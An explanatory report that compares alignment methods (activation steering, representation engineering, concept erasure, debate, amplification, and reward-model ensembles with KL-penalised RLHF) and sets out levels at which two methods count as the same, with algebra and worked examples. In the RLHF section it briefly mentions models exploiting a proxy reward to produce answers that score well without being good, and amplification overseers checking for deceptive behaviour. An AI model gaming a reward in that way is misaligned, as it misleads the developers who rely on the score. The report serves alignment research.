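# How to tell when two AI alignment proposals are the same method under different names

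## What it can mean for two alignment methods to be the same

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers have proposed many alignment methods, mostly in separate papers and under separate names, and some later turned out to be closely related. It is often hard to say how closely, because two methods can be the same in what they compute, in how they make a model behave, or in what happens inside the model as a result, and they can match in one of these respects but differ in another.

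Three groups of methods serve as cases: activation steering, representation engineering and concept erasure; debate and amplification; reward-model ensembles and conservative training objectives.

### The three cases

The methods in the steering group all act on hidden states. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has one vector of numbers per token, called the hidden state. Each layer adds its result to that vector, and the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers. Many researchers think a concept such as sentiment or refusal corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, called a concept direction.

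Activation steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs, without retraining. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed this vector from only two prompts. For example, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and took the difference. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer while the model processed a user's prompt. They wanted to bring out behaviour that prompting does not reliably produce. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

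Representation engineering started from a wish to see what a model is doing. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, divide it into reading and control. To read a concept such as honesty, they show the model texts that vary in that concept, collect the hidden states and fit a linear model to get a direction they can monitor. To control the model, they edit the hidden states or train the model to shift them.

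Concept erasure edits hidden states so that a classifier, usually any linear one, can no longer recover some concept from them. A developer might use it to stop a hiring tool from relying on an applicant's gender. Common versions of steering and erasure are both affine edits, even though the two sound like opposites. They replace a hidden state h with Ah + b, for a fixed matrix A and vector b.

Training a model requires someone to judge its answers, which gets hard once the model knows more than the judge. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) gives the example of long-term economic decisions, whose effects take years to show. Debate and amplification both address this supervision problem by having the AI system help the human during training.

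In amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who answers questions. The human then takes on harder questions by passing subquestions to that model, a new model learns to imitate the assisted human, and the cycle repeats. In the idealised limit, called HCH (for "humans consulting HCH"), a human can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In Harth's version, the debaters are copies of one model. One gives an answer with an argument, and the other attacks one step of the argument. The first must defend that step, and the dispute narrows until the contested point is simple enough for a human to check.

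The remaining case comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only a proxy, so hard training against it can produce answers that score well without being good, needlessly long ones for instance. To limit this, developers charge the model for moving away from a reference model, typically itself before this stage of training. For a prompt x, an answer y, a reward r(x, y) and a model that gives answers with probabilities π(y|x), the objective is

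expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers, and β sets the price of moving. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recall, this objective has a known optimum:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we solve this equation for π_ref and substitute the result into the objective, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

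Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and A has reward 0 and B has reward 1. The optimal model gives B about 23% of the time when β = 1 and about 86% when β = 0.25. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimal model unchanged, and so does adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt. Two objectives can therefore have different rewards and different values of β but the same optimal model.

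A reward-model ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores. Hahami and colleagues list three combination rules from earlier work by Coste and colleagues: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, meaning that they score an uncertain answer by a low estimate of its value. All three rules are limits or approximations of one pessimistic formula. Conservative training objectives apply caution elsewhere, such as in the KL penalty, in a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, or in a pessimistic objective for the language model itself.

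### Relabelling and convergence

Relabelling means presenting an existing procedure under a new name, knowingly or not. Convergence means separate groups arrive at the same procedure, or a closely related one, from different starting points. The two overlap when a group that hasn't read about an existing procedure reinvents it under a new name.

Researchers who work on steering disagree about whether representation engineering and activation engineering are the same method. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, note that representation engineering is also called activation engineering or activation steering. They chose "representation engineering" to stress that changing a model's weights can also control its representations. *Understanding Unreliability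 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also treats activation engineering and representation engineering as synonyms. Zou and colleagues, however, distinguish their work from activation engineering because it draws on reading representations as well as controlling them, and adds methods that tune the model. Both names cover adding a vector to a frozen model's hidden states, but usage differs on whether activation engineering also covers reading representations and tuning the model.

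As an example of convergence, Turner and colleagues point to inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues developed independently to make models more truthful. Like Turner and colleagues' method, ITI computes a vector and adds it while the model runs. But ITI uses trained probes to choose where in the model to intervene, adds the vector at every token position and needs dozens of samples, whereas Turner and colleagues' method adds it at some positions and can work from two samples. Debate fits neither term well, because Harth describes it as inspired by amplification, which gives it a known ancestor, and it is plainly a different procedure.

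These histories matter for credit because they help determine who should have cited whom, and people with a stake in the answer tend to disagree about it. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) imagine an inventor X and a later inventor Y who modifies X's algorithm somewhat. They remark that X is more likely than Y to call the two algorithms the same.

Whether the methods coincide is a separate matter, and the history has no bearing on it. Zhao, Lessard and Udell (2021), in *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms*, give a good example from optimisation: four algorithms with four names, published for several different purposes. Some were open reworkings of earlier ones. All four, suitably started, produce identical sequences of points. For two of them the proof takes two lines. Write gₖ for the gradient of the loss at the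 point yₖ, and η for the step size. "Extrapolation from the past" keeps a second point xₖ and follows the rules

yₖ = xₖ − ηgₖ₋₁ and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηgₖ

while "optimistic mirror descent" has the single rule

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − 2ηgₖ + ηgₖ₋₁.

Under the first pair of rules, yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ − ηgₖ = xₖ − 2ηgₖ. Rearranging the first rule gives xₖ = yₖ + ηgₖ₋₁, and substituting this for xₖ gives the second algorithm. This proof holds whether or not one inventor copied the other.

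### Six levels of sameness

Most discussions of algorithms start from two extremes, counting two programs as the same if they always give the same output, or only if their text is identical. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, calls the output test too coarse and the text test too fine, since adding a comment changes a program's text but nothing else that matters. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places algorithms between programs and the functions they compute.

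Sorting shows why the output test is too coarse. Insertion sort and mergesort produce the same output for every list of numbers, but they use different steps. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. Mergesort orders small groups and merges them into larger ones. Given 2, 4, 3, 1, insertion sort produces the intermediate list 2, 3, 4, 1, while mergesort produces 2, 4, 1, 3. On a thousand numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and mergesort makes fewer than 10,000.

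Comparing alignment methods takes more than two grades of sameness, because the methods involve training, human judges and models whose workings nobody fully understands. The six levels below are this report's working list, not an established taxonomy.

| Level | Test | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same operation | In a common notation, both methods prescribe the same steps on the same quantities. | One input on which an intermediate or final quantity differs. |
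| Special case | Some fixed setting of one method turns it into the other. | A result of the narrower method that no setting of the wider one reproduces. |
| Same optimum | The same answer probabilities maximise both training objectives. | A model that maximises one objective and falls short of the maximum on the other. |
| Same reach | Under stated assumptions, both methods can get correct answers to the same class of problems. | A problem that one method can solve under those assumptions and the other cannot. |
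| Same behaviour | On a stated set of tests, the resulting models differ no more than repeat runs of one method do. | A test in the set with a gap larger than that. |
| Same mechanism | Both methods produce their effect through the same parts of the model. | A component whose removal disables one method's effect and leaves the other's intact. |

The two sorting algorithms have the same reach, since both can sort any list. They also have the same behaviour if the test compares only outputs, but they differ in operation.

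A formula that covers two alignment methods makes each a special case of it, but does not by itself make them the same method. Blass and colleagues describe sorting exam papers by splitting them into small piles, ordering each pile by insertion sort and merging the piles. With one paper per pile this is mergesort, and with all the papers in one pile it is insertion sort. Each small change in pile size seems like a detail, but mergesort and insertion sort are clearly different algorithms. Similarly, how much two alignment methods under one formula differ depends on how far apart their settings are.

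Two methods with the same optimum can still behave differently. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* compares two variants of amplification. In one, an overseer inspects the model at intervals for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour; in the other, the model trains directly against the overseer's signal. In theory, both should approach the same limit with infinite training data, as long as it is possible to imitate HCH in a demonstrably safe way. With finite data, they may behave quite differently. Similarly, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the best of all possible answer distributions, but a given network may not reach it before training stops.

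Reach is also a property of idealisations. Harth notes that an HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but a model trained by amplification could not, because it has to answer much faster than the system it imitates. A theorem about HCH therefore concerns what amplification aims at. Most results at this level come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

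Mechanism is the hardest level to test, partly because the word has more than one meaning. Zou and colleagues use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. The algorithmic level covers the variables and functions that a network tracks and transforms, and the implementational level covers the parts of the network that do this. The test in the table applies to the implementational level. Two edits might make a model refuse the same requests, one by strengthening its representation of harm and the other by blocking the components that produce a helpful answer. Comparing the refusals alone would not distinguish the two edits.

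### Assumptions and ways of observing

Every claim of equivalence holds under some assumptions, which are easy to forget when repeating the claim. The four optimisation algorithms are equivalent when the solution can lie anywhere. Three of them originally included a projection, a step that moves the current point back into an allowed region, and Zhao and colleagues warn that some of the equivalences fail when it is included. The two-line proof above suggests why. It recovers xₖ from yₖ by reversing a step, but a projection cannot be reversed because it moves many points outside the region to the same point on the region's edge.

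Whether two methods count as the same also depends on what is compared. Zhao and colleagues give a strict definition of equivalence, which requires an invertible linear map between the internal variables of two algorithms. Their main definition, oracle equivalence, requires only that both algorithms make the same sequence of queries to the function they are optimising. One pair in their paper meets the main definition but cannot meet the strict one, because one algorithm keeps two internal variables and the other keeps one. With language models, there are more things to compare. Two steering methods might produce the same benchmark score but different text, or the same most likely next token but different probabilities for the rest.

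Doubrovinski tries to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a distance between two programs, based on how complex the steps must be to rewrite one into the other without changing what it computes. But he also proves that no algorithm can estimate this distance even roughly for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, so it gives little practical help.

Blass and colleagues doubt that any all-purpose notion of "the same algorithm" exists, and argue that different purposes call for different notions. This seems true of alignment methods too. A developer who wants to know whether published results for one method carry over to another mostly needs evidence about behaviour. A developer who plans to run both as safeguards, hoping that one catches what the other misses, learns little from similar average scores and has to ask whether both depend on the same parts of the model.

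## What algebra shows about steering and concept erasure

Activation steering, representation engineering and concept erasure all change hidden states by simple formulas. We can write these formulas in one notation and determine by algebra whether two methods are the same operation or one is a special case of the other.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All three methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in hidden-state space. The idea draws heavily on work with word vectors. In some early language models, adding roughly the same vector turned "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term, and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025. *Representation Engineering for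 Large-Language Models* (2025), another survey, describes representation engineering as built on the hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues separate the strong claim that networks represent every feature by a direction from the weak claim that they represent some features that way. The strong claim has counterexamples. For instance, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is hard to refute, and evidence for it in one case doesn't transfer easily to another. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. So whether a concept has a direction depends partly on how the researcher defines it.

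The distinction between the measurement and intervention versions of the hypothesis, which Lee and colleagues take from Park and colleagues, matters more for comparing methods. In the measurement version, which erasure relies on, a linear classifier can read the concept from the hidden state. In the intervention version, which steering relies on, adding a vector to the hidden state can change the concept. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths unifies the two versions, but their proof covers only the model's last layer, and steering often works best in the middle layers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly separates storing features linearly from reading them linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations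 they treat as the same.

### The edits in one notation

Suppose we have hidden states from texts with a concept and from texts without it. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be their respective means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀ the difference between them, and μ the mean of all the hidden states. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of δ. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Turner and colleagues' two-prompt method in effect estimates δ from one text of each kind.

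An affine edit h → Ah + b moves the class means to Aμ₁ + b and Aμ₀ + b. The gap becomes

(Aμ₁ + b) − (Aμ₀ + b) = Aδ.

The vector b cancels. Whatever an affine edit does to the gap, it does through A.

| Edit | A | b | Gap afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vector addition | I | αδ | δ |
| Projection | I − uuᵀ | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection | I − 2uuᵀ | 0 | −δ |
| LEACE | I − δwᵀ | (wᵀμ)δ | 0 |

In the table, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and α is the steering strength. The number uᵀh is how far h extends along δ. Projection subtracts the component of h along δ once, which removes it, and reflection subtracts it twice, which flips its sign.

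LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It is the affine edit that erases a concept while moving the hidden states as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance. Their formula first whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction and its coordinates are uncorrelated. It then projects out the concept and undoes the whitening. For a concept with two classes and an invertible Σ, this reduces to the last row of the table, with

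w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Since wᵀδ = 1, the matrix sends δ to zero. Projection and LEACE both move every hidden state parallel to δ, but by different distances. The distance depends on uᵀh for projection and on wᵀ(h − μ) for LEACE, which accounts for how the coordinates vary together.

Representation engineering fits into the same table. Its reading step finds a direction v and gives each hidden state the score vᵀh. One way to get v is to take the difference of the class means, which is δ again. Another is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. To see when the two agree, let p be the fraction of texts with the concept. Then

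Σ = (average covariance within the classes) + p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

If the hidden states within each class vary equally in all directions, the second term determines the direction of greatest total variation, and PCA returns the direction of δ. Otherwise, the leading direction may reflect something else that varies between texts, such as their topic. Running PCA on the differences between matched pairs of texts reduces this problem, because whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out.

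When representation engineering's control step is an affine edit, it is one of the first three rows of the table, with v in place of δ. Reading by mean difference and then controlling by addition is therefore the same procedure as activation steering. The table does not cover representation engineering's weight-tuning methods.

A single edit can also combine a change in A with a change in b. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verbs' preferences between two sentence patterns, as in "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". They ran PCA on 2,200 steering vectors, kept 50 components and fitted a regression that predicts a verb's preference. They then moved each vector along the regression's direction until the predicted preference reached a chosen value. When they chose the same extreme value for every verb, the verbs' effects on the model's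 later choices became nearly identical.

With a fixed target, this edit replaces whatever a vector had along the direction with a set amount, so it both erases and steers. If we used ordinary least-squares regression and kept all the principal components, the edit's matrix A would be exactly LEACE's, because PCA with rescaled components is a form of whitening.

### When a linear classifier can read a concept

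To erase a concept from hidden states, we need to define when it is unreadable. A linear predictor gives each hidden state h a score qᵀh + c, and a loss function penalises scores that fit the true class badly. Belrose and colleagues say that the hidden states linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant score. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, which most classifiers train on. Belrose and colleagues prove that the hidden states linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state.

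If the means are equal, the predictor cannot beat a constant under a convex loss. The average loss over each class is at least the loss at that class's average score, and the two average scores, qᵀμ₁ + c and qᵀμ₀ + c, are equal. If the means differ, the concept is readable. At the best constant predictor, where q = 0, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to q is −p(1 − p)δ. Since δ is not zero, some small change in q lowers the loss.

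Together, the theorem and the formula for the gap show that an affine edit erases the concept exactly when Aδ = 0. Vector addition has A = I, so it doesn't erase the concept, whatever the vector or strength. It moves both class means by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. A linear classifier fitted before the edit may misclassify examples afterwards, but a newly fitted one does as well as the old one did before the edit, since only the constant term needs to change.

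Reflection doesn't erase the concept either, nor does removing only 90% of the component along δ. In both cases A is invertible, so a new linear classifier can undo the edit.

Steering can still change the model's behavior because the later layers stay fixed after the edit, unlike a new classifier, which adapts to the shift. Those layers process a shifted hidden state much as they would an ordinary one with more of the concept in it.

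If we add −δ only to the hidden states of texts that have the concept, μ₁ moves onto μ₀, and by the theorem this erases the concept. But this is not a single affine edit, because we have to know or guess each text's class before deciding whether to add the vector. So whether adding −δ erases the concept or leaves it fully readable depends on which texts receive it.

A linear classifier can sometimes still read a linearly guarded concept, so "no linear classifier can read the concept" slightly overstates the guarantee. Suppose a direction gives texts without the concept a score of −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time, while every text with the concept scores 0. Both classes have mean 0, but if they are equally common, a cut-off at −0.5 sorts 83% of the texts correctly. The theorem allows this because its guarantee is limited to convex losses, and the share of correct answers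 is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a member of one class above a member of the other. The AUROC in this example is two thirds, compared with one half by chance. Equal means also do not limit what non-linear classifiers can read, and a language model's later layers are not linear.

### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the two classes are equally common, the gap is δ = (2, 0), and the covariance matrix is

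Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

A hidden state is a pair (a, b), measured from the overall mean. Each coordinate has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the classes differ on average only in the first coordinate.

| Edit | Where (a, b) goes | Gap afterwards | Average squared move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add (2, 0) to every point | (a + 2, b) | (2, 0) | 4 |
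| Reflection | (−a, b) | (−2, 0) | 8 |
| Projection | (0, b) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (b/2, b) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Add (2, 0) only to the class without the concept | (a + 2, b) in that class | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Oracle LEACE | (a − 1, b) with the concept, (a + 1, b) without | (0, 0) | 1 |

For LEACE, Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (2, −1), which gives wᵀ(a, b) = (a − b/2)/2. Subtracting that multiple of (2, 0) from (a, b) leaves (b/2, b). The average squared distance moved is the average of (a − b/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so its average squared distance is the average of a², which is 2.

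LEACE does better because b is correlated with a. It replaces a with b/2, the best linear estimate of a from b. This doesn't reintroduce the concept, because b has the same mean in both classes. An orthogonal projection removes everything along δ, including the part of a that could be estimated from b.

The example also shows how PCA can pick the wrong direction. Σ has its greatest variance along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the gap. If we projected out that direction as the concept direction, the gap would shrink from (2, 0) to (1, −1), and the concept would still be readable.

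Belrose and colleagues derive Oracle LEACE, in the last row of the table, for the case where we know each text's class. It is the smallest change of any kind that makes the class means equal. For a two-class concept, it subtracts (1 − p)δ from every hidden state with the concept and adds pδ to every one without it, so that both class means equal μ. The smallest possible erasure therefore consists of vector additions whose sign depends on the label.

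Using the label has a drawback. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that the method can increase the information a non-linear classifier can extract, even as it removes what a linear one can. Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is a single number. Texts without the concept give 0 or 1 equally often, and texts with it give 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest. If the two classes are equally common, the best guess of a text's class from that number is right 62.5% of the time.

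The class means are 0.5 for texts without the concept and 0.75 for texts with it, so Oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to the first class and subtracts 0.125 from the second. This makes the means equal, but texts without the concept can now only have the values 0.125 or 1.125, and texts with it can only have −0.125 or 0.875. Anyone who knows these four values can identify the class every time. Adding a vector to only one class causes the same problem. Ordinary LEACE applies the same formula to every text, so it cannot add information about the class.

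### What Representation Surgery proves

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that adding the difference between two class means to one class is the smallest affine edit of that class that makes the means equal. Other researchers had already used such difference vectors to steer models, but without a theoretical justification.

If we edit the class with the concept, the vectors by which its hidden states move must average −δ for the class means to match. The average squared length of these vectors equals |δ|² plus their variance, so it is smallest when every hidden state moves by the same vector. This argument doesn't assume that the edit is affine, so no other function of the hidden states does better.

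The proof gives steering and erasure a common formula only for one-class steering, and it assumes that we know the classes. In their gender-bias experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each person's gender from the hidden state. It was right 96.8% of the time on held-out data, and they edited only the hidden states that it assigned to the source class.

That experiment also lets us compare one-class addition with LEACE. The task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography. The researchers measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession. With BERT, the gap fell from 0.155 to 0.137 under LEACE and to 0.141 under one-class addition. With GPT-2, it fell from 0.168 to 0.093 and 0.094 respectively, and with Llama-2-7B, from 0.143 to 0.133 and 0.139. Accuracy on professions differed between the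 two methods by at most 0.002. The similar results make sense because both methods equalise the class means, although they are different operations.

Singh and colleagues' second theorem adds the requirement that the two classes have the same covariance as well as the same mean. The best edit then rescales the hidden states in addition to shifting them. For a single coordinate with standard deviations s₁ and s₀ in the two classes, it is

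h → μ₀ + (s₀/s₁)(h − μ₁).

They point out that the general formula was already known as the way to turn one normal distribution into another while moving points as little as possible overall. Two problems with different origins therefore have the same solution. On the biographies, this edit cut the gap further, to 0.093, 0.070 and 0.085 for the three models. It also broke up clusters that can remain after the means are made equal. Afterwards, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, the rate expected by chance in that dataset.

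### What MidSteer adds

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) claim in *MidSteer* that standard steering and LEACE are formally equivalent. They use "standard steering" to mean projection when removing a concept and reflection when switching it to its opposite. Their definition of steering starts from adding a multiple of a vector to the hidden state, but in both of these cases the multiple depends on that state. Their result therefore doesn't cover adding one fixed vector to every hidden state, as Turner and colleagues do.

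The result also assumes standardised data, with mean zero and identity covariance. Setting μ = 0 and Σ = I in the LEACE row of the table makes w equal to δ/|δ|² and turns the row into projection. The full assumption is stronger than necessary, because the two matrices agree whenever Σ⁻¹δ points along δ, meaning that variation along δ is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. The two vectors b then also agree if the overall mean has no component along δ. In the worked example the two coordinates are correlated, so projection and LEACE give different answers.

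For switching, Gaintseva and colleagues derive LEACE-Switch, the smallest affine edit that reverses the covariance between the hidden states and the concept. It subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts. In the worked example, it sends (a, b) to (b − a, b) with an average squared move of 6, compared with 8 for reflection. On standardised data, LEACE-Switch and reflection are the same edit.

Their most general method, MidSteer, turns one concept into another. Let σ₁ be the covariance between the hidden states and a label that marks the source concept, and let σ₂ be the same for the target concept. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, their formula becomes

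h → h − tσ₁ + tσ₂, where t = σ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (σ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹σ₁).

The number t estimates how strongly the source concept is present. MidSteer replaces that much of the source concept with an equal amount of the target concept. LEACE and LEACE-Switch are both special cases of MidSteer. Setting σ₂ = 0 gives LEACE. If every text has exactly one of the two concepts, then σ₂ = −σ₁ and the formula gives LEACE-Switch.

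Adding a fixed vector is not part of the MidSteer family, because it only shifts the overall mean, which every edit in that family leaves unchanged.

Experiments by Gaintseva and colleagues agree with the algebra. They edited an image generator to produce motorcycles when asked for horses, and reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer all succeeded. But reflection and LEACE-Switch work in both directions, so they also degraded the images when the prompt asked for motorcycles. The score for how well those images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with reflection and 53.3 with LEACE-Switch, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

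A test on Llama-2-7B-chat tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness. At the highest strength highlighted in the paper, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346, and the baseline, called vanilla steering, raised it slightly to 0.380. That baseline again belongs to the projection and reflection family, so the results do not show whether MidSteer beats adding a fixed vector.

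### Which methods coincide

The clearest case of one operation with two names comes from concept erasure. One group published mean projection, which removes the direction between the class means. Another published spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the directions to remove from the covariance between hidden states and labels. Belrose and colleagues show that the two are mathematically equivalent when the concept has two values, because that covariance then points along the difference between the means. Activation steering and representation engineering also share an operation when representation engineering finds a concept's direction by taking a difference of means and controls the model by adding that direction to its activations.

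Projection and LEACE are closely related, but they are identical only under the conditions on Σ and μ given above. Although both erase the concept, they can affect a model's performance differently. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, once with SAL and once with LEACE, and measured how badly each model then predicted text, in bits per byte. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. An experimenter who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech, since some of the damage came from the method of erasure.

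*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both LEACE and a later method, SPLINCE, from one framework, but the two methods differ. Both erase the concept, and SPLINCE must also preserve the covariance between the hidden states and the label of another task, such as a person's profession. The two can therefore produce different edits from the same data.

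Steering, which adds a fixed vector to every input, and concept erasure share only the direction δ, and their aims are nearly opposite. Steering pushes the model towards one side of a distinction but leaves the distinction intact, whereas erasure tries to remove it. This matters for toxicity because, as Singh and colleagues explain, a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might produce more toxic text.

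They also tried both ways of adding the vector in GPT-2 large, where 25% of completions were toxic before the edit. Adding it only to hidden states closer to the toxic mean reduced this to 16%. This approximates the one-class edit that erases the concept. Adding it to every hidden state reduced toxic completions to 11%, with slightly worse predictions on ordinary text, though by the theorem this edit leaves the concept as readable as before.

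## What algebra shows about steering and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model's weights further on new examples, while activation steering leaves them unchanged. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Steering Works* that both are forms of one operation, a change to the weights whose strength developers can adjust while the model runs. Their algebra is short and correct, but it's less clear how much we can learn from it about the methods.

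### One formula for three methods

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which turn an input vector h into Wh + b, for a weight matrix W and a vector b called the bias. Suppose we change W by ΔW and b by Δb, and scale the two changes by m₁ and m₂. The output becomes

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb).

Subtracting the original output leaves the shift

Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb.

Xu and colleagues obtain three methods by choosing which terms to keep. Local fine-tuning, which trains only selected weights, keeps both the weight change ΔW and the bias change Δb. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps only ΔW and saves memory by writing it as a product BA of two thin matrices. Steering keeps only Δb.

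| Method | Shift | Depends on the input? | Numbers to train in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local fine-tuning | m(ΔWh + Δb) | Yes | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | mBAh | Yes | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | mΔb | No | 4,096 |

Steering by adding mv to a layer's output at every token is exactly equivalent to increasing the layer's bias by mv, because both give Wh + (b + mv). Turner and colleagues' method adds its vector at only some token positions, so a fixed bias cannot reproduce it.

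LoRA differs from steering even at rank 1, where ΔW = uaᵀ and the shift is (aᵀh)u. The shift lies along u, but its size and sign depend on the input. If aᵀh is 2 for one token and −1 for another, LoRA adds 2u to the first and subtracts u from the second, whereas a steering vector adds the same vector to both. Steering is not a special case of LoRA either, because it can produce a shift when h = 0, where LoRA's shift is zero.

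A trained LoRA may still end up close to a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 LoRAs on one layer of Gemma 3 12B for tasks such as always choosing the safe option. They recorded the vectors that each LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost every pair of vectors pointed in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. On one task, a constant vector extracted from the LoRA matched it in early layers, although the results varied more and generalised less well. This similarity does not follow from the formula, because a rank-64 update can spread its shifts over 64 dimensions.

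The input-dependent term matters in some cases. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors improved mathematics scores about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all pairs of model and dataset. Where they fell short, LoRA usually matched full fine-tuning.

### The preference and utility curves

Xu and colleagues compared the three methods on two open models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a classification task about psychopathic tendencies, open-ended questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Each question came with one answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

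preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Suppose the model gives the two answers probabilities of 6% and 2%. Its preference is 1.1 and its utility is −2.4. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −4.6. The model now favours the concept more strongly but is less likely to give either answer. Xu and colleagues intend utility to measure whether the output is coherent and does the task. It's a rough measure, since a fluent third answer lowers utility as much as gibberish does.

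They then varied the strength m and found similar curves for all three methods. Preference rose roughly linearly at first, then flattened. Utility peaked near m = 0 and fell in both directions. Their explanation is that training concentrates hidden states in a limited region, and that later layers handle a state badly once an edit pushes it outside that region. Formulas based on this idea fitted the curves closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula has eight, so a close fit to a smooth curve is weak evidence for the explanation.

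Almost any edit should produce curves like these. A smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Training optimised the model at m = 0, so a large change in either direction will probably make its text worse. Preference flattens because a transformer rescales its hidden states before later layers use them, so once the edit is much larger than the original state, doubling it barely changes the result.

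*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a limit of this kind for a transformer steered by vector addition. It also proves, in a simplified model, that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as the strength grows, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than those that belong to it. This result also suggests a best range of strengths, without assuming anything about a region of valid hidden states. The similar curves are useful to a developer choosing a strength, since all three methods can be pushed too far, but they don't show that the methods work through the same parts of the model.

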